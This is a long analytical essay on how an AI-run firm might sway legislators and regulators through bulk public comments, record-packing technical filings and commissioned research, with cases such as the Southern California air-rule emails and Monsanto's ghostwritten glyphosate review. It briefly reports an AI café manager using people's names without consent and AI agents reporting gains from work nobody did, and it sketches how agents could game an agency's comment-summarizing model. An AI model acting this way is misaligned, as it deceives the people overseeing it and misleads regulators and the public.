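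A firm can send its draft to anyone in Congress, but only a member can introduce a bill or offer an amendment, and only an agency can issue its rules. McKay compared the written requests of 866 groups on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. The predicted chance that a group would get an amendment it wanted rose from 7% to 26% with campaign contributions. Some of that gap may exist because groups give to senators who already agree with them. Even so, a group that sent a request without a contribution usually got nothing, and most of the amendments never entered the bill.

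*Buying Amendments?* (McKay 2019) argued that contributions are more likely to succeed when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting negative attention. The 1,500-watt amendment fits that description well, but the firm would still have to find that legislator. Schneier and Sanders left this part to people because the AI tools they imagined could supply neither access nor money. They and Nay thought AI lobbying might have more effect in state legislatures. An AI-run firm could adapt its amendment for all 50 states in an afternoon, but it would need a willing legislator in each one.

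That member also has to answer for the text. In June 2026 the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, published an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded:". Luna had to explain publicly that her staff had used AI to correct a draft and had not edited the result. A member who offered the 1,500-watt amendment could face harder questions from safety groups, and would probably want to know in advance who at the firm could help answer them.

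## Public comments in bulk

Legislators can more easily defend an amendment, and regulators can more easily drop a rule, if the public seems to support the change. Firms often try to create that impression. A mass comment campaign sends an agency many similar comments, meant to show how many people care about a rule. Writing the comments took little work long before AI, because thousands of people can sign the same letter, and finding those people is harder.

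### How a campaign works

The organizer starts with a contact list, which may include a company's customers, a group's members or names a vendor has collected, and sends those people a message that describes the rule and links to a web page with a ready-made letter. Visitors add their name and address and press a button, and software emails the letter to the officials or files it on the agency's website. The organizer then announces the total number of letters to officials and reporters, few of whom will read many of them.

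CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company, sells software for most of these steps. Wilkins's *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* lists some of the features the company advertises, including forms that fill in automatically and an AI message generator that can vary the wording and subject line. Varying the text helps because officials can easily spot and group identical letters. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, posts one copy of a mass-mailed letter to represent thousands, according to Marcum and Haddad's *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (2026).

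An AI-run firm could operate such software, plan the outreach and write every letter, but it would still need people to respond. In a 2025 campaign in Southern California, CiviClick contacted more than half a million people and produced more than 20,000 messages, about one for every 25 people. At that rate, the space-heater firm would get about 1,440 comments from its 36,000 annual customers. It would probably get fewer, because CiviClick used a database of what it calls advocates, and few heater buyers have a view on the deadline for a safety switch.

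A firm could submit comments under the names of people who never agreed to it, much as Mona, the AI manager of a Stockholm café, used the names of Andon Labs employees.

People were faking public comments in bulk before today's chatbots existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) took comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not block or slow particular websites. The FCC's net neutrality proposals drew more than 20 million comments, largely because of a bot-farm scheme, according to *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026). A modern language model could word each fake comment differently, which would remove the easiest sign of fraud.

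### The Southern California vote

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent nearly two years on two rules to cut smog-forming nitrogen oxides from gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules set rising sales targets for electric models, and manufacturers would have paid a fee on each gas appliance, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths.

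Southern California's air district usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item. Before its board voted on pollution rules in June 2025, the district received more than 20,000 emails against them, and the board rejected the rules by 7 to 5. The Los Angeles Times used public records to trace the emails to a company called CiviClick (*Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments*, 2026). Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who had hired CiviClick, is also a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, which owns the Southern California Gas Company (SoCalGas). Klink did not respond when the newspaper asked who had paid for the campaign.

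The emails made the district's staff suspicious. One thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several came from a single CiviClick address but carried different people's names. The shared address alone proves little, since a service that forwards other people's letters might send them all from its own.

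Staff then wrote to 172 people whose names appeared on comments. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. Because the other 167 did not answer, the number who had not knowingly sent a message could be anything from three to 170. The district called the check inconclusive. Mary Nichols, who led California's state air board for 17 years, wrote in the Los Angeles Times of a "flood of fake comments", but five replies are too few to support that claim.

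Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, suggested that the three people might have forgotten, since nearly a year had passed. He may be right, because it is easy to forget pressing a button under a letter someone else wrote. If so, the letters are weaker evidence of how strongly people felt.

Clevinger also denied that AI had written the letters in this campaign, though he said other clients were using the tool. He said confidentiality agreements prevented him from explaining how the company had generated the comments or found the people. A Sierra Club campaigner told Takemura that he was highly skeptical of the denial. The case is therefore good evidence that a vendor with a large list can send a regulator comments in bulk, but weak evidence about AI. Clevinger called the outreach "grueling work at times", and an AI-run firm could give much of that work to AI agents.

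### Did the emails decide it?

Officials inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article in a trade magazine that the platform had "made the ultimate difference", but he was advertising his own success, and the article also promoted CiviClick. A spokeswoman for the district would not say whether the campaign had swayed the board.

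The emails were one part of a much larger effort. By Klink's own account, almost 40 local governments, nearly 100 business and community groups and a Democratic candidate for governor opposed the rules. SoCalGas and its allies had encouraged mayors and other officials to write letters, testify and pass resolutions. Before the vote, Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California’s boldest clean-air plan in decades* described how a coalition that included SoCalGas had weakened and delayed the rules.

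After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7 to 4 to consider less strict options. According to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, members worried about costs to property owners and manufacturers, and about whether the electric grid could meet the extra demand. The rules would have passed if two members had changed their minds, so the emails could have mattered, but so could a call from a mayor. The emails probably made it easier to vote no for members who were already hearing the same objections from people they knew. An AI-run firm could buy the emails much more easily than organize the mayors.

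Environmental and health advocates asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate possible fraud. Neither had opened a formal investigation by March 2026. That month, Nastri told the board that the agency was considering a "more aggressive" way to check the comments.

### Ten people in the Bay Area

Stronger evidence of false names comes from a smaller campaign around San Francisco, where the regional air district was considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. The Common Sense Coalition emailed the district's board members through Speak4, a platform that advertises its use of AI. The San Francisco Chronicle found at least ten people who had not agreed to the emails sent in their names, according to CleanTechnica (2026). Advocates asked the attorney general and three district attorneys to investigate (Sierra Club, 2026).

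The coalition belongs to the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron. The Council denied that the campaign had used AI. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports at least 85 emails. Ten disowned letters in a campaign of about that size suggest far more misuse than three in a campaign of 20,000. In the spring of 2026 the district's staff recommended delaying the rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory.

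Green also found that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while the Council was campaigning against the rule. The Council did not respond to questions about what the money was for. Takemura dates the emails to 2025, before the payment, so the payment does not show that Chevron funded them.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails sent through CiviClick in support of a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named on the emails had not sent them.

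### What a large number is worth

Federal agencies have little legal reason to care how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine, both former federal officials who had to read and respond to comments, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not require agencies to consider volume. An agency that receives a thousand copies of one objection still has only one objection to answer, and it may have several to answer from a single comment with test data.

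Very large campaigns have become more common. Regulations.gov, the website where more than 200 federal agencies take comments, published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of rules account for much of this. The first increase, about sixfold, came years before chatbots were available, so AI cannot be the main cause. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, is studying how agencies process comments, including with AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

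The number of comments matters more outside the legal process. The South Coast board includes elected officials, who have reason to care how many voters object to a fee. Reporters can put a total in a headline more easily than they can summarize a thousand letters. As with legislators' letters to agencies, software that removes the effort of writing comments makes a large total less informative, though the total looks just as large.

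Until September 2026, a firm could raise the total on Regulations.gov without any of those people. Anyone who attached a file to a comment could say it contained comments from several people and enter any number up to 999,999. The site added that number to the public count of comments received. In July 2026 Marcum and Haddad described testing this on a Bureau of Land Management rule. The count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

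Reporters relying on the same counter had cited 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal about federal grants, but the site had posted only 164,654. Agencies don't post every comment, so a gap doesn't prove cheating. Marcum and Haddad also checked a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found that the numbers of comments received and posted were close for most of them. The oddest exception was a maintenance order for one Airbus Canada aircraft model, which had 656,575 comments received and four posted. They could not prove that someone had inflated the first number, but they could think of no other explanation.

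The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question from the form on September 4, 2026. Six days later, it changed the label to show that the count includes unpublished comments. It did not correct the old totals, and the test rule still showed more than a million comments in October.

### Names, consent and identity

With that shortcut closed, a firm that wants many genuine comments needs real people who agree to submit them. California has tried to protect that requirement by law. Senator Christopher Cabaldon introduced Senate Bill 1159 shortly after the Los Angeles Times reported on the South Coast emails, according to the newspaper's *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). CiviClick supported the bill and said its platform already complied. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

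According to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), this part of the new legislation makes clear that comments at local meetings must come from real people, not AI bots. The text of the act, which GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) reproduces, also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a human being has contacted a government agency. It excludes AI systems from the "persons" who can take part under seven state laws, including those on public records, open meetings and rulemaking. People may still use AI for their own comments if they send about as many as an ordinary person would.

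The ban applies only to fakes made with AI. CiviClick and the Bay Area group both deny using AI. If they are telling the truth, the ban would not have covered either campaign, even where the names were false, though other fraud laws might have.

The act also leaves the position of an AI-run firm unclear. California's public records law still counts a corporation as a person, and the legislature's findings mention "legally recognized entities capable of genuine participation in democratic governance." But the permission to use AI covers human beings acting for themselves and does not mention companies. A firm whose human owner reads and signs its comments would probably be safe. If an agent filed a comment that nobody had read, a court might have to decide whether it came from the company or from the software.

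Agencies may also struggle to enforce the act. It lets them use the detection tools that another California law requires AI developers to provide. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), those tools detect AI-made images, audio and video, so they would be little help with an email. Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that it put barriers in front of the public without doing much about fraud.

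Checking identity would be more effective. Both air districts have considered replacing email with a website for comments. If the site sent each commenter a confirmation link, a firm that had only a list of names could not comment under them. A stricter site could require proof of identity through a system like Sweden's BankID, and then software could not comment as a member of the public. But each extra step would discourage some genuine commenters. Agencies have to weigh that loss against the harm from fake comments, which can lead officials to doubt real ones too.

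### Citizens with the same tools

AI can also help people who have no lobbyist. A couple in Kent, UK, built a service called Objector after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours on the planning process while opposing plans to turn a nearby building into a mosque. Objector reads a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objection and writes letters and speeches. Experts have warned that it could overwhelm planning offices, but its users have real objections of their own.

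In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested a system at Google DeepMind in which an AI agent interviews a person about a policy question and then argues for that person in a discussion with other agents. Another AI system drafts the joint policy. In the main experiment, 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. They did this through an agent, by joining the discussion themselves, and by giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone.

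Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having an agent better than the single system. The agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part in person, and 82% of the gap in fairness. The results are encouraging for people who would otherwise say nothing, but the participants were dividing a hypothetical budget, and the other agents in the discussion represented invented people.

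Anthis and colleagues also ran 5,947 discussions among simulated people to see what gave an agent influence, which they measured by how close the final budget came to the one its person wanted. Agents had more influence when they spoke later or when their instructions told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less.

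Two neighbors with the same opinion could therefore get different results because one had a better model or gave it better instructions. Companies would have an advantage, since they can test thousands of instructions before a discussion starts. They could also offer agents to the public. If the heater firm gave its customers a free agent to comment on the safety rule, each comment could come from a real person who had agreed to it, but the firm would choose the model and write most of the instructions, which its customers might never see.

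## Technical information supplied to regulators

If Congress passed the heater safety bill, an agency would have to write the test that each new switch must pass. A single comment from the space-heater firm, full of measurements and cost estimates, might give the agency a dozen objections to answer. A party that files enough of this material can exhaust the agency's staff and everyone else trying to keep track of the rule.

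### Information capture

The law professor Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for cases in which regulated companies gain control over an agency's decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, blames Congress and the courts for never requiring anyone to filter the information. Participants therefore have reason to send too much rather than too little. In a later version of the article, Wagner (2011) adds that nothing in administrative law limits how much parties may send or ensures that others can keep up.

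Agencies must answer significant comments, and because their staff cannot know which objections a judge will later consider significant, they have reason to answer any that looks technical. A company's lawyers have reason to raise every point they can think of, because courts often refuse to hear an argument that nobody made during the comment period. Holm and Goodwin (2025) call this "packing the record" in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, and expect more of it since *Ohio v. EPA*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court put an air pollution rule on hold. The majority thought the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had probably failed to answer one industry comment adequately, though the dissent questioned whether anyone had raised the issue.

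Carpenter and Moss count something as capture only if the industry intended it. By that definition, a company that swamps an agency with technical information because its lawyers are cautious would not have captured it, even if the damage to the rule were the same.

### What one comment costs an agency

Suppose the heater firm argues that the proposed test rejects switches that work well in real homes. An agency engineer has to find that claim in the comment, get the supporting data and check the measurements. An economist may have to redo the agency's cost estimate, because a test that rejects good switches makes heaters more expensive. The staff then decide whether to change the test and explain their decision in the final rule, and the agency's lawyers consider whether that explanation would survive a lawsuit. If the staff change the test substantially, they may have to publish a new proposal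 and take comments again.

Safety groups would want to rebut the claim too. But if the firm files on the last day and the agency holds no second round for replies, they get no formal chance to do so.

Suppose a detailed comment raises ten new points, and each point takes the agency ten hours: four to check the evidence, four to write the answer and two for legal review. Handling ten such comments would take 1,000 hours. A team of five people who can each give the rule 30 hours a week would finish in just under seven weeks.

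If AI made these comments so cheap to produce that the agency received 100 of them, and every point were new, the work would take 10,000 hours, or more than a year. But different firms' agents would find many of the same points. If 70% of the points repeated others, and staff needed an hour to recognize and group each repeat, the total would fall to 3,700 hours, or about 25 weeks. If the agency also used AI, sorting the repeats might take almost no time, and writing each answer might take one hour instead of four. Staff would still spend six hours per new point on evidence and legal review, so the total would be 2,100 hours, or 14 weeks.

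On these assumptions, the agency's own AI recovers more than half of the lost time, but the rule still takes twice as long as it did with ten comments. The heater firm would spend $144,000 a year on the new switches, so each week of delay would save it about $2,800. The extra seven weeks would save it roughly $20,000, probably far more than its agents' comments would cost.

The result depends heavily on the share of new points, because staff take ten times as long to handle a new point as a repeat. A firm that wanted delay would therefore do better to have its agents look for new objections than send more comments. The agency could save time by skipping weaker objections, at some risk in court, or by dropping the disputed test, which would give the firm what it wanted.

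### Who files, and whose comments change rules

Holm and Goodwin examined all 88,925 comments on five climate and energy rules that agencies proposed under President Biden. Individuals sent 98% of the comments, but the vast majority of these were copies of fewer than ten templates. Organizations sent long technical documents, including a 43-page comment from two natural gas trade groups. Large environmental groups also submitted large amounts of material, so the main divide was between organizations with expert staff and everybody else. Holm and Goodwin measured this divide by counting keywords, which shows who raised which topics but not whether agencies did what they asked.

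According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), early studies found little evidence that commenting gave industry disproportionate influence, but later research with more data found that it did. One of the later studies, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), compared what commenters wanted with how agencies changed their rules. Together, the later studies found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have an outsized effect. However, an agency that moves toward what businesses asked for may have had good reasons of its own.

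Tran and colleagues also describe a study in which Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups, and Love thinks they did so to build a record that would stand up in court. If he is right, much of the work that comments create for agencies has no effect on the rule's content, so a firm could delay a rule without persuading anyone.

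The largest data set on the subject suggests that comments matter more when an agency decides to change something. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to split them into separate claims and match those claims with provisions of the rules. Agencies took wording directly from 11% of the matched comments on provisions they modified and 26% of those on provisions they added. Human reviewers confirmed 80% of a sample of these cases.

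Those shares leave out all comments on provisions that did not change. In the proposals that Spangher and colleagues could compare with a final rule, agencies kept 80,246 provisions unchanged, dropped 70,279 and modified only 12,466. Matching words also do not prove that a comment caused a change, because the agency may have heard the same suggestion in a meeting first.

Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract every source cited in 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as comments from companies. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as companies. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so companies may be leaving the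 legal argument to their associations.

The political scientist Roger Pielke uses the term "honest broker" for an expert who widens the range of options available to officials, whereas an "issue advocate" argues for one of them. Tran and colleagues think civil society groups acted more like brokers and companies more like advocates. They found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture.

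This is weaker evidence against Wagner than it seems. Her theory concerns the volume of material an agency has to work through, and a comparison at equal length removes differences in volume. Tran and colleagues also excluded supplementary attachments such as reports, where a company trying to pack the record would put much of its material. Some of the 40 cases were only requests for information, so the agency had no final rule to defend in court and less reason to answer everything. A company that reports its own costs also has no outside source to cite.

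### What language models can write

Spangher and colleagues also tested how well language models write comments. They gave five models the proposed rules from 558 cases and asked, in effect, how each rule should change. Other models then compared the answers with what people had written about the same rules.

The models were good at sounding like human commenters. Between 65% and 82% of the types of argument and features of style in their comments also appeared in human comments on the same rule, but only 18% to 30% of their claims matched a human claim. They commented on 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, while people concentrated on 46%. About 60% of the claims by one model, GPT-5-mini, were procedural, compared with 16% of human claims. Only 5% of its claims opposed what the agency proposed, compared with 30% of human claims.

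Telling a model to write as a labor union changed its stance but barely changed its arguments. Giving the model facts helped more. Supplying GPT-5 with evidence from comments on other rules raised the share of its claims that matched human ones from 18% to 25%.

Good comments could score low on this test because it measures resemblance to human comments, so a sound objection that nobody else had raised would count as a miss. Of the models' claims, 55% to 63% made a new point on a topic that people had raised. In the heater calculation, new points are the ones that take ten hours each. Spangher and colleagues did not test how many of these claims a court would consider significant, and an agency might answer a generic procedural complaint in one sentence.

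GPT-5, the newest model tested, ran at a low reasoning setting. An AI-run firm could use a stronger model and give it the firm's own records, so these scores probably understate what such a firm could do now.

### Software that reads the comments

Agencies have been automating their side of the process too. Cary Coglianese, a professor of regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by subject. Software now does this quickly and, in his view, rather effectively. According to Spangher and colleagues, at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze comments. The Office of Head Start, which runs a federal program for young children, has tried language models for this.

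Letting software draft agencies' answers to public comments is more contentious. In October 2025 a student advocacy group, the National Student Legal Defense Network, sued the Department of Education to find out how far it uses AI in rulemaking. Skerry (2026) reports in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for Public Citizen, that the group says the department appears to have used AI to review and answer comments. Public Citizen opposes any use of AI by agencies in writing rules. Skerry adds that a court might require an agency to explain how it prompted its software and how staff checked the results.

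In the heater calculation, AI helps the agency most with repeated claims, and it may save enough staff time on these for the agency to cope with ordinary campaigns. It helps less with new technical claims, because someone still has to find out whether they are true.

A model that reads comments may also have leanings that a commenter can learn. When the models in the DOCKET test addressed the same issue as a human commenter, most of them agreed most often with government or industry and least often with labor unions. Human commenters also agreed with unions less than with most other groups, but the models agreed with unions even less. Spangher and colleagues worry that software with these tendencies would reduce a hundred thousand comments to what a typical lawyer would have said. However, they tested models that wrote comments, and a model might behave differently when it summarizes them.

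An AI-run firm could exploit such habits systematically. If the agency used a commercial model, the firm's agents could buy access to it, have it summarize hundreds of versions of a comment, and file the version whose summary featured the main point most prominently. They could also split one objection into several with different wording, so that the software treated each as new. None of this would require a false statement. Public Citizen wants agencies to disclose which AI they use, which would help the public check the results but also tell the firm which model to practice on. Agency staff could guard against this by reading a random sample of comments and all of the long technical ones.

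Officials could also misuse the software. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told a panel covered by Government Executive that officials could instruct it to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. A similar instruction to ignore comments about safety would benefit industry without any firm having to file anything.

### Data that only the firm holds

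Most of what a model can write about a proposed rule is analysis of public sources, such as the proposal, earlier rules, published research and injury statistics. AI can help anyone produce more of this analysis. A safety group could check the agency's reasoning on heaters for about the same price as the heater firm could, so neither would gain much advantage from the analysis alone.

Private data is different because an agency that needs it to set a limit or estimate a cost usually has to get it from the company that holds it, whether a person or a language model writes the comment. The heater firm knows how many customers returned a heater because the switch tripped too early, and the switch's manufacturer knows how often it failed in factory tests. A drug company has the results of its own trials, and a refinery has its emissions readings. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former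 EPA regulators, who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

A company that controls the data can choose what the agency sees. Suppose the switch manufacturer puts 20 batches through the proposed test and four fail. If it submits only those four, the test looks impossible to pass, although the other 16 passed. The company may also ask the agency to keep the figures confidential, which would prevent safety groups from checking them.

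Agencies can sometimes demand information that companies don't volunteer. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, will not approve a new drug without trial results. But the company usually designs the trials, and it can also pay outside researchers to study its data.

An AI-run firm might keep better records than its competitors, because its agents could log every order and complaint. But regulators would have reason to doubt those records, since HurumoAI's agents reported a 40% performance gain from work that nobody had done. An agency can check public analysis by repeating it, but it has to audit private data or trust the company. Tran and colleagues think that companies' comments on AI rules rely more on the company's status and experience than on outside evidence. An established manufacturer may be able to rely on its status and experience, but a heater seller with no engineer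 for the agency to call would probably have to hand over its raw test files.

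## Commissioned research, expert witnesses and manufactured doubt

When an agency distrusts a company's own data, the company can pay outside researchers to study the same question. Much of this research is sound, and regulators rely on it. Some of it is manufactured doubt, designed to make a settled scientific finding look uncertain. Cigarette makers did this for decades. Lawsuits later forced them to release millions of pages of internal documents, so historians can follow the method step by step.

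### The tobacco method

In December 1953, as new studies linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the big American cigarette companies met the public relations executive John Hill at the Plaza Hotel in New York, as the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway recount in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Hill persuaded the companies that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On his advice, they set up and paid for the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 to fund studies.

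The committee spent much of its money on the general biology of disease and on causes of cancer other than smoking, such as heredity. A study of inherited cancer could be sound and still help the companies by giving them another cause to point to. Choosing the questions required someone who knew the field well enough to guess which ones would have useful answers. AI agents could do much of that work today.

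The companies also chose what to publish. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* recounts how they hid their knowledge that smoking was dangerous and nicotine addictive. Withholding a result takes almost no effort, but the company has to control the data. Owning the laboratory helps, and Philip Morris bought one in Germany.

Recruiting scientists whom the public would respect was harder to do in bulk. The companies could fund the work, but they had to find and persuade these people one at a time. The committee's first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist and former president of the University of Michigan. From 1979 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, helped R.J. Reynolds give away $45 million for medical research, according to Oreskes and Conway. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*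 reports that when secondhand smoke became an issue, Philip Morris planned regional teams of "independent" experts under a coordinating scientist and American lawyers.

The last step was to present the message to regulators. Around 2000 the Food and Drug Administration commissioned an expert committee to report on tobacco products that might be less harmful. Philip Morris contacted the committee and cited Canadian expert panels that included industry scientists, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute*. The committee then invited several tobacco companies to share information. Lawyers and consultants helped shape what the companies told the committee, and the companies were pleased with the report, though this doesn't prove that they changed it.

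The tobacco industry borrowed part of this method from the sugar industry. Sugar companies set up a research foundation in 1943, and in 1954 the tobacco committee hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* describes. A company that wanted to learn the method then had to hire someone who knew it, but an AI-run firm could learn most of it from the published documents.

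A 1998 legal settlement dissolved three of the tobacco industry's research bodies, and a 2006 court ruling banned US tobacco companies from recreating them. Other industries faced no such ban. *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), by the epidemiologist David Michaels, takes its title from a 1969 tobacco memo and describes consulting firms that sell similar services to makers of other hazardous products. A company without its own scientists could hire one of these consulting firms.

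### What sponsorship does to results

A company can benefit from paying for a study without corrupting it. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* cites a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, which combined 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials. In the review, industry-sponsored studies reported favorable results on whether a treatment worked 1.27 times as often as other studies, and reached favorable conclusions 1.34 times as often. So if 50 of every 100 independent trials reported favorable results for a drug, about 64 of every 100 industry-sponsored trials would.

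The gap probably comes from choices that the standard measures of study quality don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of its rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Industry studies did about as well as others on those measures, and better on keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment, so poor technique does not seem to explain the gap. Companies may also run large trials mainly on drugs they already have good reason to think will work.

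*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found the same tendency in a more recent set of 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favored the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Industry had some role in every trial, so the comparison does not cover fully independent research.

Sponsorship may matter even more for literature reviews, where the author decides which studies to believe. In *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, three of four reviews funded by makers of artificial sweeteners had results favorable to drinks containing them, compared with one of 23 reviews without industry funding. Four reviews are too few to estimate the effect reliably. The pattern also has exceptions, such as a meta-analysis of animal studies of statins (cholesterol drugs),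 in which the studies without industry money found larger benefits than those with it.

### The glyphosate review

In April 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review that found no risk to human health from glyphosate, the active ingredient in Monsanto's weed killer Roundup. The named authors were Gary Williams of New York Medical College, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of a Canadian consultancy. They thanked Monsanto scientists for support but listed none of them as authors.

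In 2017 a lawsuit by people who blamed Roundup for their cancer made Monsanto's e-mails public. In one, an employee planning another paper suggested that Monsanto could keep costs down by doing the writing itself, while outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak." The employee added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). Another employee hoped the review would become "the" reference on the subject, Oreskes and the researcher Alexander Kaurov wrote in Undark (2025).

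Kaurov and Oreskes found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate, and that scientists and policy documents kept citing it without criticism after the e-mails became public. In July 2025 they asked the journal to retract it. Martin van den Berg, one of the chief editors, said that nobody had ever raised the matter with him. He finished his inquiry in a month, and the retraction appeared in late November.

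Van den Berg objected mainly that Monsanto employees had apparently helped write the paper without credit. The authors had also based their conclusion about cancer only on Monsanto's unpublished studies, though other studies existed. According to Nestle (2026), they may have taken payment from the company without disclosing it. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, replied that the acknowledgments had described Monsanto's role properly.

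In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (2026), Borgert, Abdollahi and 64 other scientists call on the journal to reverse the retraction. They argue that van den Berg found no scientific error, that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, and that later reviews with access to those studies reached the same conclusion. Williams's college looked into the ghostwriting claim in 2017 and found no evidence for it. The signers include Helmut Greim, who led another glyphosate paper now under investigation, and someone who edits the journal that published that paper.

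The evidence of ghostwriting is still strong, because a Monsanto employee described it in private and had no reason to make it up. But ghostwriting does not make a paper's conclusion wrong, and whether glyphosate causes cancer remains in dispute. The World Health Organization's cancer agency called it "probably carcinogenic" in 2015, while the EPA considers it unlikely to cause cancer in people.

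By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this case offers stronger evidence of intent than of any change in policy. Borgert and colleagues say that regulators assess the underlying studies and don't rely on reviews, and they cite a European agency's finding that ghostwriting would not have altered its assessment. The EPA says its next assessment will not rely on the retracted paper, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). But Mother Jones obtained a memo showing that the EPA had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote a second paper, from 2013, and had kept relying on it, according to SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026). David Kirkland, a co-author of that paper, denies any ghostwriting. The publisher is investigating both that paper and Greim's, according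 to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026).

Monsanto saved money by doing the writing in-house. An AI-run firm could do it for almost nothing, but it would still need people like Williams, Kroes or Munro as named authors. Most large journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. In the campaign to reverse the retraction, Borgert and colleagues used AI to turn their own summaries into a rough first draft of an editorial, but the editorial carries weight because 66 people put their names to it.

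### Papers in bulk

Some research now requires little more than a computer and a public dataset. Suchak and colleagues (2025, *PLOS Biology*) examined papers that use a large US government health survey to link one factor, such as a nutrient, to one disease. They found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. They suspect that AI tools and paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of mass-produced papers, account for much of the rise. They could not show which papers AI had written, and nothing suggests that regulated companies ordered them.

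The method would suit a company well, though. Suppose the space-heater firm wants evidence that the new cut-off switch makes no difference to fires. Its agents could analyze public injury records in perhaps 200 ways by varying the years, the definition of a heater and the adjustments for old wiring. Each version might be defensible alone, but if the firm published only the three most favorable, readers could not tell how it had chosen them.

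Paper mills were growing quickly before AI agents could do this. Richardson and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, estimated that suspected paper-mill output was doubling every year and a half, while the scientific literature as a whole took about 15 years to double. In 2025 some publishers, including PLOS and Frontiers, responded by tightening their checks on papers built from open health datasets. Most journals still depend on volunteer reviewers, who, like agency staff, can be overwhelmed.

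### How weak studies change a review

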